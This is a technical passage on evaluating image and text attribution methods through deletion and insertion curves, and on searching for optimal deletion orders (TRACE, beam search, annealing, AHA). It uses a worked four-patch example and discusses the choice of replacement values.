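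Tied values do not determine an order, so they need an extra rule. Wang and Wang treat the lower-numbered part as less important. In the four-patch example, the values from occlusion, equal-weight LIME and RISE all become the permutation 1, 2, 3, 4, from least to most important. LIME and RISE give the patches equal values, but they are tested as if they had ranked patch 4 most important, only because it has the highest number. The Shapley values give the permutation 4, 1, 2, 3.

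Researchers still publish attribution values but test only their ranking. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026) estimates how much each patch of each video frame contributes to a class logit, and evaluates these estimates by subtracting the MoRF area from the insertion area. On short clips of human actions, the difference for ranking image regions was 0.43 for its method, 0.54 for a rival propagation method and −0.03 for random scores. Replacing every score with its rank would leave all three figures unchanged, so they are evidence about the ranking but not about the sizes of the contributions.

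### The best order

Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts such a metric should use a method like LIME and test it afterwards, when they could search directly for the explanation with the best result. TRACE carries out this search over permutations, with three possible objectives:

- TRACE-Mo looks for the ranking with the lowest MoRF(r).
- TRACE-Le looks for the ranking with the highest LeRF(r).
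- TRACE-Le−Mo looks for the ranking with the highest LeRF(r) − MoRF(r).

(The formula for TRACE-Le in Wang and Wang's paper has "min", but their text and results show that they maximise it.)

The third objective requires important parts both to lower the output when they are missing and to preserve it when they are kept. Up to a constant factor, it equals the area between the two curves, which Samek and colleagues had already proposed as a measure. Zhou and Shah also optimise this quantity, which they express as "comprehensiveness" minus "sufficiency". Comprehensiveness is the average fall in output during MoRF deletion, and sufficiency is the average shortfall during insertion.

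Finding the best order for a real image takes a search algorithm, which the next section describes, but the four-patch example is small enough to solve by hand. The three striped patches are interchangeable, so the sum depends only on when patch 4 is deleted.

| When patch 4 is deleted | Outputs along the way | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 3.4 |
| Second | 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 3.6 |
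| Third | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0 | 3.8 |
| Last | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.2, 0 | 3.2 |

The lowest sum comes from deleting patches 1 to 3 and then patch 4, so TRACE-Mo ranks the zebra's head last. The highest comes from deleting two striped patches, then patch 4, then the remaining striped patch. Because LeRF starts at the bottom of the ranking, TRACE-Le puts that remaining striped patch first and the head second. TRACE-Le−Mo cannot choose between these two rankings, since the difference is 0.2 for both. (A later section deals with such ties.)

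The falls in output show why TRACE-Mo puts the head last. When the empty image has an output of 0, the sum equals the total of all the falls, each multiplied by its step number. Deleting patch 4 first gives 1 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4. Moving it to the end delays the fall of 0.2 by three steps, which adds 0.6, but brings the fall of 0.8 forward by one step, which subtracts 0.8 and lowers the sum to 3.2.

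If patch 4 were worth more than 0.267, deleting it first would give the lower sum. A striped patch's Shapley value is also 0.267, so the two rankings change at the same point in this example. Like the Shapley values, TRACE-Mo also depends on how one divides the image into patches. If the stripes fill five patches instead of three, the head moves to first place. TRACE-Le still ranks the head second, because only one striped patch has to remain until the end, however many there are.

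The ranking from the Shapley values is already optimal for TRACE-Mo and TRACE-Le−Mo. None of the four methods compared earlier reaches the best LeRF result, which requires placing patch 4 between striped patches. A list of values can produce that order only by giving different values to patches that the network treats alike, which the symmetry axiom forbids. When patch 1 has to come first, the asymmetric values of Frye, Feige and Rowat are (0.8, 0, 0, 0.2), which do give the best LeRF result.

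An order contains a region of every size, each inside the next, but even in the best order, a region may not be the best of its size. Møller and colleagues prove that every region in the best order is the best of its size if the best set of each size contains the best set of the size below. The example meets this condition for keeping patches, since the best single patch is a striped one, the best pair adds the head, and any third patch may follow. It doesn't meet the condition for deleting patches, because the best single patch to remove is the head but the best three are the stripes. TRACE-Mo therefore uses an order with no fall in the first two steps to get a large fall at the third, so removing only its top-ranked patch produces no change.

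### What a rank refers to

Wang and Wang favor TRACE because a rank, unlike an attribution value, refers to a defined procedure. If TRACE-Mo ranks patch 4 last, patch 4 is deleted last in the order that gives the lowest sum of outputs. Anyone who can query the network can repeat the deletions and see the same outputs, although confirming that no other order gives a lower sum takes much more work. This is an advantage over an attribution value whose weighting is unknown. But a rank is still meaningful only if the report states the parts, the reference value and which of the three objectives the search used, and a full report of a Shapley value would need similar details.

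They go further with an example from medical imaging. If TRACE highlights an area of a scan, they write, masking that area will change the prediction and preserving it will keep the prediction the same. This is a claim about a region, but an order alone does not specify where the region ends, so the boundary comes from the heatmap.

To draw one, Wang and Wang give each part the value

colour(i) = (rank(i) / d)^α

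Here rank(i) counts upwards from the least important part, so the most important part has rank d and the colour value 1. The exponent α is a free choice. They describe it as controlling the size of the highlighted area, like the choice of a colour scale. For the TRACE-Mo ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, from most to least important, three choices of α give these values:

| α | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
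|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

Suppose a viewer sees every patch above 0.4 as highlighted. With α = 1, all three striped patches are highlighted, and masking them lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.2. With α = 2, only patches 1 and 2 are highlighted, and with α = 4, only patch 1 is. Masking either set leaves the output at 1.0. So masking the highlighted area can change the prediction for one map but not for another, even though both maps show the same order.

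The numbers in the heatmap contain no information beyond the rank. For a given α, every image cut into 49 patches receives the same 49 values in some order, whether one patch determines the whole output or all of them contribute equally. A value of 0.56 therefore does not mean that a patch is about half as important as the top patch, since a different α would give the same patch a different value. Wang and Wang also interpolate between patches to smooth the picture, so many pixels have colours that match no patch's rank.

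Zhou and Shah also convert their best ranking of words into numbers, but they add signs to show which words count for the verdict and which count against it. A ranking alone doesn't show this, and in a review that calls a film "truly innovative although slightly cursory", some words count against a positive verdict. To set the signs, they shift all the ranks by the same amount, chosen so that as many words as possible have the same sign as their occlusion value, which comes from deleting that word alone.

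Wang and Wang think the deletion process shows TRACE better than a heatmap does. They print a series of pictures in which the least important patches disappear first. In a photograph of a snake, one of the last areas to disappear is a small bump on the ground in the top left corner, and they suggest that the network may mistake it for part of the snake.

### One order or the average of all orders

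Shapley values average over all d! deletion orders, while TRACE selects the order with the best sum. Wang and Wang describe these as two perspectives on deletion and leave the relation between them to future work.

In the example, deleting the patches in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 lowers the output by 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Like the Shapley values, these falls add up to 1.0, but each one is the effect of a deletion that somebody can carry out. For instance, removing patch 3 lowers the output by 0.8 once patches 1 and 2 are gone. However, patch 3 is assigned the 0.8 only because it was the last striped patch left, and an equally good order would assign it to patch 1 or 2. The falls also need not follow the ranking, since patch 1 ranks first here but causes no fall. Anyone who presents an order should therefore print the outputs beside it, which takes only d + 1 queries.

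Some researchers still assign attribution values but choose a single path or optimise the order of the values. In *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue, much as Wang and Wang do, that the values from integrated gradients and similar methods are ambiguous because different paths from the reference input give different attributions. They favour a path that concentrates high values on the indispensable features. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) note, as Wang and Wang do, that deletion and insertion results depend only on the order of the values. They train a network to optimise those results directly, but it still produces a map with a value for every pixel. Because the training optimises the order of these values, a good result gives no reason to interpret the distances between them.

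## How the best deletion order is found

Four patches have only 24 deletion orders, so one can try them all and pick the best. An image cut into a 7 × 7 grid has 49 patches and 49! orders, or about 6 × 10⁶². The output depends only on which patches remain, so different orders share many of the same evaluations, but 49 patches still form 2⁴⁹ sets, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. A computer that evaluated a thousand sets per second would need almost 18,000 years to evaluate them all. Practical methods therefore evaluate a tiny fraction of the sets and usually cannot prove that the order they return is the best.

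### Why no fast exact method is known

Wang and Wang state that the search for the TRACE-Mo order is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows polynomially with its size would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof starts from one of these, the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest round trip through a list of cities. Each patch represents a city, and they set the output with the first i patches visible equal to the cost of travelling from the i-th city to the next. The outputs would then sum to the cost of the trip, so a fast algorithm for TRACE-Mo would also find the cheapest trip.

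The proof fails as printed, because the output depends only on which patches are visible. Suppose patches 1 and 2 of four are visible. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 requires the output to equal the cost of going from city 2 to city 3. The order 1, 2, 4, 3 requires the cost from 2 to 4, and the order 2, 1, 3, 4 requires the cost from 1 to 3. The network receives the same image in all three cases and can return only one number. Wang and Wang point out that the images along any single order all differ, but the same image occurs in many other orders.

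The conclusion is still correct and can be proved using a different problem, minimum linear arrangement. The input is a graph, a set of points and a list of edges that each join two of them. The task is to place the points at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on along a line so that the total length of the edges is as small as possible. Michael Garey, David Johnson and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1976 that this problem is NP-hard.

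To turn it into a deletion problem, let each point be a part of the input, with x = 1 if the part is visible and x = 0 if it is not, and let the output be

v(S) = Σ over edges (a, b) of |x_a − x_b|

This counts the edges with one end visible and the other removed. If the parts are deleted in order of position, an edge between positions 2 and 5 counts after the second, third and fourth deletions, so the number of times it counts equals its length. The outputs after each deletion therefore add up to the total length of the edges, and the best MoRF order is the arrangement with the smallest total length. A small network can compute this output with two simple units per edge, so a fast algorithm that found the best order for every network would also solve minimum linear arrangement. The same argument applies to TRACE-Le if the output is the number of edges minus v(S).

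This is a worst-case result about networks built to encode a graph. It rules out a fast exact method that works on every network (unless every problem in the family has one), but a trained image classifier may be much easier to search.

### Greedy search

Greedy search, the simplest approach, chooses one patch at a time. For TRACE-Mo, Wang and Wang repeatedly delete the remaining patch whose removal leaves the lowest output. For TRACE-Le, they fill the ranking from the bottom, each time deleting the patch whose removal leaves the highest output. With 49 patches, this takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 queries. Greedy search finds the best order if the patches' contributions add up, as in a linear model.

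In the four-patch example, deleting one striped patch has no effect, so greedy MoRF search deletes patch 4 first. The outputs then add up to 3.4, but they add up to 3.2 in the best order, which deletes the three striped patches before patch 4. Greedy LeRF search reaches the best possible sum, 3.8, by deleting two striped patches, which doesn't change the output, and then patch 4.

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025) explain in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* that greedy deletion goes wrong because removing one patch of an important object may not hide enough of it to change the output. They therefore start from a black image, repeatedly add the patch that leaves the output lowest, and reverse the resulting sequence to get the deletion order. In the example, they would add patch 4 first, because it raises the output to only 0.2, and then the stripes. The reversed order deletes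 the stripes first and gets 3.2.

But starting from the other end is not always better. If the stripes were worth 0.3 instead of 0.8, the best order would delete patch 4 first, and the reversed search would not find it.

| Value of the stripes | Greedy deletion from the full image | Greedy addition to the empty image, reversed | Best MoRF sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

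Each search looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a step that changes the output little now but leads to a larger change three steps later. With twice the queries, one can run both searches and keep the better order.

### Beam search

Zhou and Shah look for the best deletion order with a beam search, which keeps several unfinished orders at once. They start with every word of a sentence as a candidate for the top rank. At each step they extend each order they have kept by every word not yet in it, add up the outputs so far, and keep the B best orders. With B = 1 this is a greedy search, which keeps only one order. The score must be a sum over steps so that the search can compare unfinished orders.

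They used it to explain a RoBERTa model that classifies the sentiment of film-review sentences. The sentences had 19 words on average, which already allows about 10¹⁷ orders. The score was comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, the averaged form of LeRF − MoRF. With B = 100, the results were:

| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 |
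| Occlusion | 0.469 |
| Random order | 0.006 |

A method that optimises a score should beat methods that do not, so the size of the gaps is more informative than the ranking. LIME, which does not use this score, gets 90% of what the search achieves, while occlusion gets only 65%. Zhou and Shah report little improvement beyond B = 10, which suggests that either short sentences are easy to search or a wider beam makes the same mistakes.

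The four-patch example shows how a wide beam can still fail. After two deletions, the orders that start with patch 4 have the lowest sums, followed by those that delete it second. The best order has not yet lowered the output. If the search treats every order separately, the beam must hold at least seven of the 12 possible two-patch beginnings to keep the one that leads to the best order. Wang and Wang make the same criticism more generally, calling beam search a relaxed greedy scheme that does not consider the deletion process as a whole.

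They also say that greedy search does not apply to LeRF − MoRF, because it produces different orders for the two tests. That is true of their version, which starts from opposite ends of the ranking. Zhou and Shah avoid the problem by always starting from the top. Once they have chosen the top words, they know which words to remove and which to keep, so they can compute both outputs at every step. A one-step search of this kind reaches the best difference, 0.2, in the four-patch example.

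### Simulated annealing

Wang and Wang's main method starts with a complete order and improves it. At each iteration it swaps two randomly chosen patches and recomputes the score. It always accepts a better order, and accepts a worse one with probability

exp(δ / T)

where δ is the (negative) change in score and T is a number called the temperature. For probabilities, T starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 0.1% per iteration. At the start, the method accepts an order that is worse by 0.1 about 37% of the time. After 1,000 iterations it does so about 7% of the time, and after 2,000 almost never. The early tolerance lets the search leave an order that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

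The result also depends on how the search changes the order. Suppose the search has reached the greedy order from the example, which deletes patch 4 first and has a sum of 3.4. Swapping patch 4 with the next patch in the order raises the sum to 3.6, and moving it one place further raises it to 3.8. A search that swapped only neighbours in the order and accepted only improvements would therefore stop at 3.4. Swapping the first patch with the last lowers the sum to 3.2. Turning one order of 49 patches into another takes at most 48 swaps if any two patches can be swapped, but can take up to 1,176 if only neighbours can. Wang and Wang compared seven kinds of change on 100 images, and swapping arbitrary patches gave the best results.

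They also gave several search algorithms 200 seconds each. Annealing did best, followed by hill climbing, which accepts only improvements. Both beat a genetic algorithm and tabu search. The researchers suggest the problem may have few local optima, meaning orders that no single swap can improve. If so, finding the best order for a typical photograph is much easier than one might expect from the hardness proof.

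### Comparing the result with the optimum

Wang and Wang test whether annealing comes close to the best order by computing a bound that they call complete search. For every number k, they find the set of k patches whose removal together lowers the output most, and they add up the resulting outputs. No order can have a lower MoRF sum, because deleting its first k patches cannot lower the output more than deleting the best set of k patches.

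In the example, the best single patch to delete is patch 4, which leaves 0.8. The best pair is patch 4 and a striped patch, which also leaves 0.8, and the best three are the stripes, which leave 0.2. The bound is therefore

1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 2.8

The best order gets only 3.2, because the best pair includes patch 4, the best three do not, and a deleted patch cannot be restored. A gap between a search result and the bound can therefore mean either that the search missed the best order or that the best sets are not nested.

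On images cut into 16 patches, annealing came so close to the bound that the gap is almost invisible in Wang and Wang's plots. This is strong evidence that it finds nearly optimal orders at that size. They could even have computed the exact optimum from the same outputs. Let B(S) be the lowest possible sum from the moment when only the parts in S are left. Then

B(S) = v(S) + the smallest B(S without i) over all i in S

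with B(∅) = v(∅). Working upwards from the empty image, this procedure, known as dynamic programming, fills in one number for each of the 65,536 sets of 16 patches, and B(N) is the best MoRF sum. In the four-patch example, B is 2.2 if a striped patch goes first and 2.4 if patch 4 does, so the best total is 1.0 + 2.2 = 3.2. For LeRF − MoRF, one puts v(S) − v(N without S) in place of v(S) and looks for the largest sum. A 5 × 5 grid has 33.5 million sets, which would take about nine hours at a thousand queries per second.

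Wang and Wang's main comparison uses 49 patches, too many for either the bound or the exact method to be practical. They explained the predictions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs and measured LeRF − MoRF, replacing deleted patches with black. The score is a sum over all steps, so 31.69 means the LeRF and MoRF curves are about 0.65 apart on average.

| Method | LeRF − MoRF | Seconds per image |
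|---|---|---|
| Annealing, 5,000 iterations | 31.69 | 200.6 |
| Annealing, 1,000 iterations | 29.83 | 40.2 |
| Annealing, 100 iterations | 28.42 | 4.1 |
| Greedy LeRF search | 27.09 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 16.24 | 0.005 |
| RISE | 14.52 | 5.2 |
| Extremal perturbation | 13.41 | 29.0 |

Grad-CAM is a white-box method that combines a late layer's activations with their gradients. On five other networks, TRACE scored 1.7 to 2.7 times as high as the best of eight existing methods.

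Greedy search gets 85% of the best score in about 1/300 of the time, so it is the sensible default for anyone who does not need the last few points. Annealing was still improving between 1,000 and 5,000 iterations, so the true optimum for 49 patches may be higher than 31.69, by an unknown amount. The score after only 100 iterations probably comes from a search that started with the greedy order, as Wang and Wang recommend. A random order scores 0 on average, and 100 random swaps would be unlikely to raise it to 28.

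The time also depends on the number of queries. One complete order requires up to 96 new outputs for the two curves, so 5,000 iterations can take almost half a million queries. That is practical for a small classifier on one's own computer but too expensive for a large model behind a paid API.

### Diminishing returns

Greedy search would have a guarantee if the output were submodular, meaning that adding a part to a set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first one. If the output also starts at 0 and never falls as parts are added, then by a classical theorem the k parts chosen greedily achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the output of the best k parts. The output of the four-patch example meets these conditions, since a second striped patch adds less than the first.

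*Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds an explanation method on this theorem. The method groups an image's patches into regions using an existing heatmap, then adds regions greedily. Its objective rewards regions that resemble the target class on their own and whose removal makes the rest of the image resemble it less. It also rewards certainty in the network's prediction and variety among the regions, with all four terms weighted equally by default. The paper offers a proof that the objective is submodular, provided each added region contributes to the interpretation.

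Later work has abandoned that claim. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, study the usual combination of keeping and removing,

F(S) = v(S) + v(N) − v(N without S)

and show that it cannot be submodular unless it is simply additive. The reason is short. Adding part i to the empty set raises F by v(i) − v(∅) + v(N) − v(N without i). Adding i last, when every other part is already there, raises F by exactly the same amount. If returns can only diminish as the set grows, but are equal at the beginning and the end, they must be the same all the way through.

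In the example, patch 1 raises F by 0.8 when added to an empty set, by 0 when added to patch 2, and by 0.8 when added to patches 2 and 3. The last gain is large because removing the chosen set now removes every stripe. The 63% guarantee therefore does not cover LeRF − MoRF searches, although they may still work well in practice.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in a successor also titled *Less is More*, acknowledge that the objective of their method, LIMA, need not have diminishing returns and that only experiments justify the search. LIMA builds the ranking from both ends. In each round it scores all the remaining regions, puts the best one at the top, and picks one of the eight worst for the bottom. For 49 regions this takes 805 evaluations, compared with 1,225 for an ordinary greedy search. Each evaluation can need two queries, one for the chosen regions and one for the rest, so with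 about 50 further queries the total is at most 1,660.

They tested LIMA on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, had classified correctly. LIMA's insertion score was 0.744, compared with 0.675 for the 2024 method, 0.535 for RISE and 0.359 for KernelSHAP. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.093, compared with 0.135, 0.162 and 0.281 for the same three methods. An explanation took nine seconds for CLIP but more than three minutes for a larger model called LanguageBind. RISE used 500 queries and KernelSHAP 1,000, so part of LIMA's advantage may come from using more queries. LIMA also compares images by the features the network computes for them, which an API that returns only class probabilities would not supply.

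### Searching fewer candidates

The number of queries in a greedy search grows with the square of the number of regions, because each step scores every remaining region. Many of these queries score regions that were clearly unimportant from the start. PhaseWin scores all the remaining regions once, accepts the best, discards those whose gains fall below a set fraction of the best gain, and re-scores only a small group of promising ones before the next full scan. With fixed settings, the number of queries grows linearly with the number of regions. The first version, *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), reports more than 95% of the greedy search's performance with about 20% of the computation.

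Gu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the faster search comes close to the greedy one under certain conditions. They model an image much like the one in the four-patch example, with regions that fall into groups. The first region from a group adds most of the evidence, and further ones add little. The guarantee only compares two approximate searches, so it does not limit how far either is from the best order.

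Walker and colleagues reduce the number of queries in another way. One of the vision transformers they explain divides an image into 196 patches, for which a full greedy search takes 19,306 queries. They first add patches to a blurred image until the output reaches 90% of its original value, which took 48 patches on average, and fix these at the top of the ranking. Then they order the rest by the reversed deletion search. At each step they test only 28 candidates from an existing heatmap, so the whole search needs at most about 5,500 queries. The search itself doesn't require white-box access, but this version does because the heatmap is computed from the network's attention weights and gradients.

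On 5,000 images, their method had an insertion score of 0.856, while the best of seven other methods had 0.761. Its deletion score of 0.232 was worse than the best of the others, at 0.196. They attribute the worse deletion score to choosing the top patches for insertion alone. The difference between the two scores was still the highest, at 0.624 against 0.565. An explanation took 13.3 seconds for the network with 196 patches and 1.1 seconds for one with 49.

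Walker and colleagues then convert the order into attribution values. Ideally, each patch's value would equal the change in output when the patch is added, averaged over insertion and deletion. But these changes do not always decrease along the ranking. In their example, the output starts at 0 and then becomes 3, 3 and 4, so the second patch would receive 0 and the third 1, reversing their ranks. They therefore compute the closest smooth curve whose steps only shrink, and take the values from it. These values preserve the order but no longer measure the effect of adding any particular patch.

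### Training a network to produce the order

The methods described so far start a new search for every image. Schinagl and colleagues instead train a second network, the explainer, to produce a good ranking immediately. They call the method Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA) because the computation used for training is spread over all later explanations.

Training needs gradients, and sorting does not provide useful ones. A slight change in a part's score usually leaves the order as it was, and then at some point two parts suddenly trade places. AHA replaces the sudden change with a gradual one:

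1. The explainer gives every pixel a score, and the method averages the scores within the squares of a grid.
2. It compares each square's score aᵢ with evenly spaced target positions pⱼ, using −(aᵢ − pⱼ)² as a measure of how well square i fits rank j.
3. It adds random noise and divides by a temperature. After taking exponentials, it repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of this table until each adds up to 1. The entries now state to what degree each square holds each rank.
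4. For each k, it adds up a square's degrees for the top k ranks. The result is a soft mask that replaces each square partly, instead of entirely or not at all.
5. It runs the classifier on the masked images and adjusts the explainer to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score.

Suppose two squares have scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the target positions are 1 and 0.5, and there is no noise. At a temperature of 0.05, the first square holds the top rank to a degree of 0.73 and the second to a degree of 0.27. At 0.01, the degrees are 0.993 and 0.007, which is close to ordinary sorting. Moving the scores further apart has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so training encourages clear differences between scores.

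Schinagl and colleagues randomly vary the size and position of the grid so that the explainer cannot specialise in one way of dividing the image. They test only 16 steps of each deletion curve. They can also adjust the explainer for a few more steps on the single image it will explain.

The comparison used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a vision transformer, and averaged results over black, grey and blurred replacements. TIS, the strongest competing method, removes sets of patches inside the transformer and averages the resulting outputs.

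| Method | Insertion − deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| Metric-Driven Attributions | 0.456 | 13.645 |

AHA's network does better without searching the image than Metric-Driven Attributions does by searching it. AHA ranks individual pixels, while Metric-Driven Attributions ranks patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A pixel ranking can follow the outline of an object, so it has more room to improve the score. The two methods also optimise somewhat different versions of the test. When Schinagl and colleagues repeated the comparison with Walker and colleagues' images and settings, AHA still led, by 0.716 to 0.624.

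AHA is fast only after training, which took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards and must be repeated for each new classifier. Including training, AHA needs less computation in total than Metric-Driven Attributions after about 1,200 explanations, and less than TIS after about 14,000. Training also requires suitable images and, more importantly, gradients that pass through the classifier. AHA is therefore not model-agnostic, unlike greedy search or annealing, and nobody outside the company that runs the model could train AHA for it through an ordinary API.

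A trained explainer can also miss what is specific to the model it is explaining. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a classifier on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, then explained it with an explainer trained on the original classifier. Without refinement, the explainer highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. It highlighted the circle, which the retrained classifier relied on, only as they added refinement steps. A search that queries the retrained classifier from the start avoids this problem.

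*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also uses direct optimisation, mainly on language models. It optimises how well the top-ranked components preserve a model's output as more of them are kept. One experiment applies the method to an image, ranking the 196 patches of a photograph of a dog and a cat by their effect on the difference between the dog and cat logits. The paper takes the good result only as a sign that the algorithm works on images, because the experiment measured the same curve that it optimised.

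### Using the best and worst orders as a scale

Even someone who prefers attribution values can use these searches to interpret deletion scores. One such score, Samek and colleagues' area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average fall in output as one deletes the most important parts first (Zhou and Shah call it comprehensiveness). Researchers often compare such scores between networks, but the range of possible scores can differ by network.

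In the four-patch example, any one of the three striped patches is enough to add the 0.8, and the network's AOPC is 0.36 for the best deletion order and 0.24 for the worst. A second network that needs all three striped patches to add the 0.8 has an AOPC of 0.76 for the best order and 0.64 for the worst. Even the worst explanation of the second network scores far above the best explanation of the first, because deleting any one striped patch removes the second network's 0.8.

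Normalized AOPC corrects for this by placing each score between the two extremes:

normalized score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

The best order now gets 1 and the worst gets 0 on both networks. An order that deletes patch 4 first has a normalized score of 0.67 on the first network, where it is a fairly good order, and 0 on the second, where it is the worst possible one. Its AOPC before normalization is 0.32 on the first network and 0.64 on the second, which would suggest that it explains the second one better.

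For LeRF − MoRF, one search finds both the best and worst scores. Reversing an order swaps the two curves and changes only the sign of the score, so the worst score is minus the best. In Wang and Wang's results, RISE scores 14.52 on ResNet-18 and 25% higher, 18.18, on the larger DenseNet-161. The best scores that TRACE found on these networks were 31.69 and 35.25. On the normalized scale, RISE gets about 0.73 and 0.76, so most of the apparent difference comes from the networks.

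With up to about 20 parts, dynamic programming finds both ends of the scale exactly. With more parts, the search can miss the best order. Every method then scores too high, and a method that finds a better order than the search did scores above 1. If the search works better on one network than on another, the normalized scores are again not quite comparable.

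## What it means to remove part of an input

Scores, regions and deletion orders all summarise v(S), which depends on the reference value the investigator puts in place of the missing parts.

Suppose the outputs in the four-patch example came from covering patches with black. Suppose also that a light blur would hide the zebra's head completely but leave half the evidence in the stripes, so that three blurred striped patches still add 0.4 to the output. Blurring then changes all three kinds of explanation:

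| | Black | Light blur |
|---|---|---|
| Output with all four patches replaced | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value of each striped patch | 0.267 | 0.133 |
| Shapley value of patch 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Smallest region whose removal pushes the output below 0.5 | Patches 1–3 | All four patches |
| Deletion order with the lowest MoRF sum | Stripes first, head last | Head first |

### Black, blurred and realistic replacements

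Painting a patch black removes everything it contained, but creates an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the network's training data. If the output then falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the black square itself. Blurring the patch keeps the image closer to an ordinary photograph, but leaves some of the evidence. Wang and Wang describe this as a trade-off between deleting a feature and preserving the distribution. Filling a patch with a uniform colour, such as the dataset average, hardly changes it if it already has that colour.

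In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much information existing replacements remove and how unusual they make an image. As a replacement spread across an image, they used the shrinking of the logits as a sign of lost information, and the distance to the nearest training example in the network's internal features as a sign of how unusual the image had become. Replacements that removed more information also produced more unusual images. The researchers then gave a ResNet-50 classifier images made up entirely of the replacement. An empty image should give every class about the same logit, but for most replacements the network confidently predicted particular classes.

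A generative model can instead fill the hole with a realistic continuation of the surroundings, which is known as inpainting. Picard and colleagues object that this can put the evidence back. In one of their examples, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. If the investigator removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, and the classifier's output stays the same. If the investigator removes the dog, the generative model may fill that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky". In another example, two very different masks led to almost the same reconstructed picture, and therefore to the same deletion score.

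### Asking about the model or about the data

Replacing a patch with black measures how the network responds to the altered image. With inpainting, or with samples chosen to fit the visible parts, the result also depends on which features occur together in the data. If stripes almost always come with a zebra's head, a generative model that receives the three striped patches will paint a head in patch 4. Removing the patch then barely changes the output, even though the network uses the head. Conditional Shapley values depend on the data in the same way.

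Sara Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that out-of-distribution inputs make it hard to tell whether a network does worse because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection too weak. For a given trained network, replacing the features is clearly what caused any drop in performance. A network for which masked inputs were normal would be a different network, because it would have been trained on different data.

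Hase and colleagues' own objection is that these explanations may not reflect what the network learned from its data, as people assume they do. When an input is unlike anything in the training data, the output depends heavily on the network's random starting weights and on settings its developer chose. They give the example of a language model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. Its predictions are explained by replacing the word with a special mask token and comparing the outputs. The mask token never occurred in this training, so the data did not determine the output for it. Two networks could therefore agree on every real word and still produce different importance values.

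This is a good reason to avoid strange inputs when studying what a network has learned. It matters less to an engineer who wants to know what happens when dirt covers part of a camera lens, because images with a dark patch are exactly the inputs the engineer is asking about.

### Does the choice matter less for large patches?

Wang and Wang tested how patch size affects the problem. They deleted randomly chosen patches, from single pixels to squares of 32 by 32 pixels, covering up to about 15% of a photograph, and recorded the probability of the predicted class. When the patches were filled with black, smaller patches made this probability fall faster for the same deleted area. The scattered black dots themselves probably disturbed the network. Lost information is an unlikely explanation, because a missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours, which remain visible.

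The output fell more slowly with blurred patches than with black ones, and the gap shrank as the patches grew. Wang and Wang reason that black fully deletes the information and blurring fully preserves the distribution, so if both give the same result, neither leftover information nor a shift in distribution can be affecting it much. They conclude that the effect of the reference value can be negligible for large patches.

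Their scores for images cut into 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide, mostly support this. On ResNet-18, the best LeRF − MoRF score that TRACE found was 31.69 with black, 32.51 with the average colour and 33.84 with blurring. On five of the six networks, the same existing explanation method came first with all three reference values. The exception was AlexNet, where TRACE's score rose from 21.83 with black to 26.78 with blurring, and RISE moved from fifth of eight existing methods to first. Similar scores also do not show that the best order for black patches is similar to the best order for blurred patches.

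The choice of replacement matters much more when the parts are single pixels. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using different replacements, including noise, uniform colours and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much that a researcher could pick a replacement to make a favoured method win. Insertion gave more stable rankings on ResNet-50 across 11 replacements. But about 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was out-of-distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as in LeRF − MoRF, did not make the rankings stable.

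Even in a linear model, the best order for deleting features can depend on what replaces them. In the lender's model from earlier, an income of 40 thousand dollars adds 0.4 to the score and one year in the current job adds 0.1. If removal sets a feature to zero, deleting income first lowers the score fastest. If removal instead lowers each feature by half a unit, the score falls by 0.005 for income and 0.05 for job tenure, so job tenure should go first. Occlusion and plain gradients, respectively, gave these two orders for this model.

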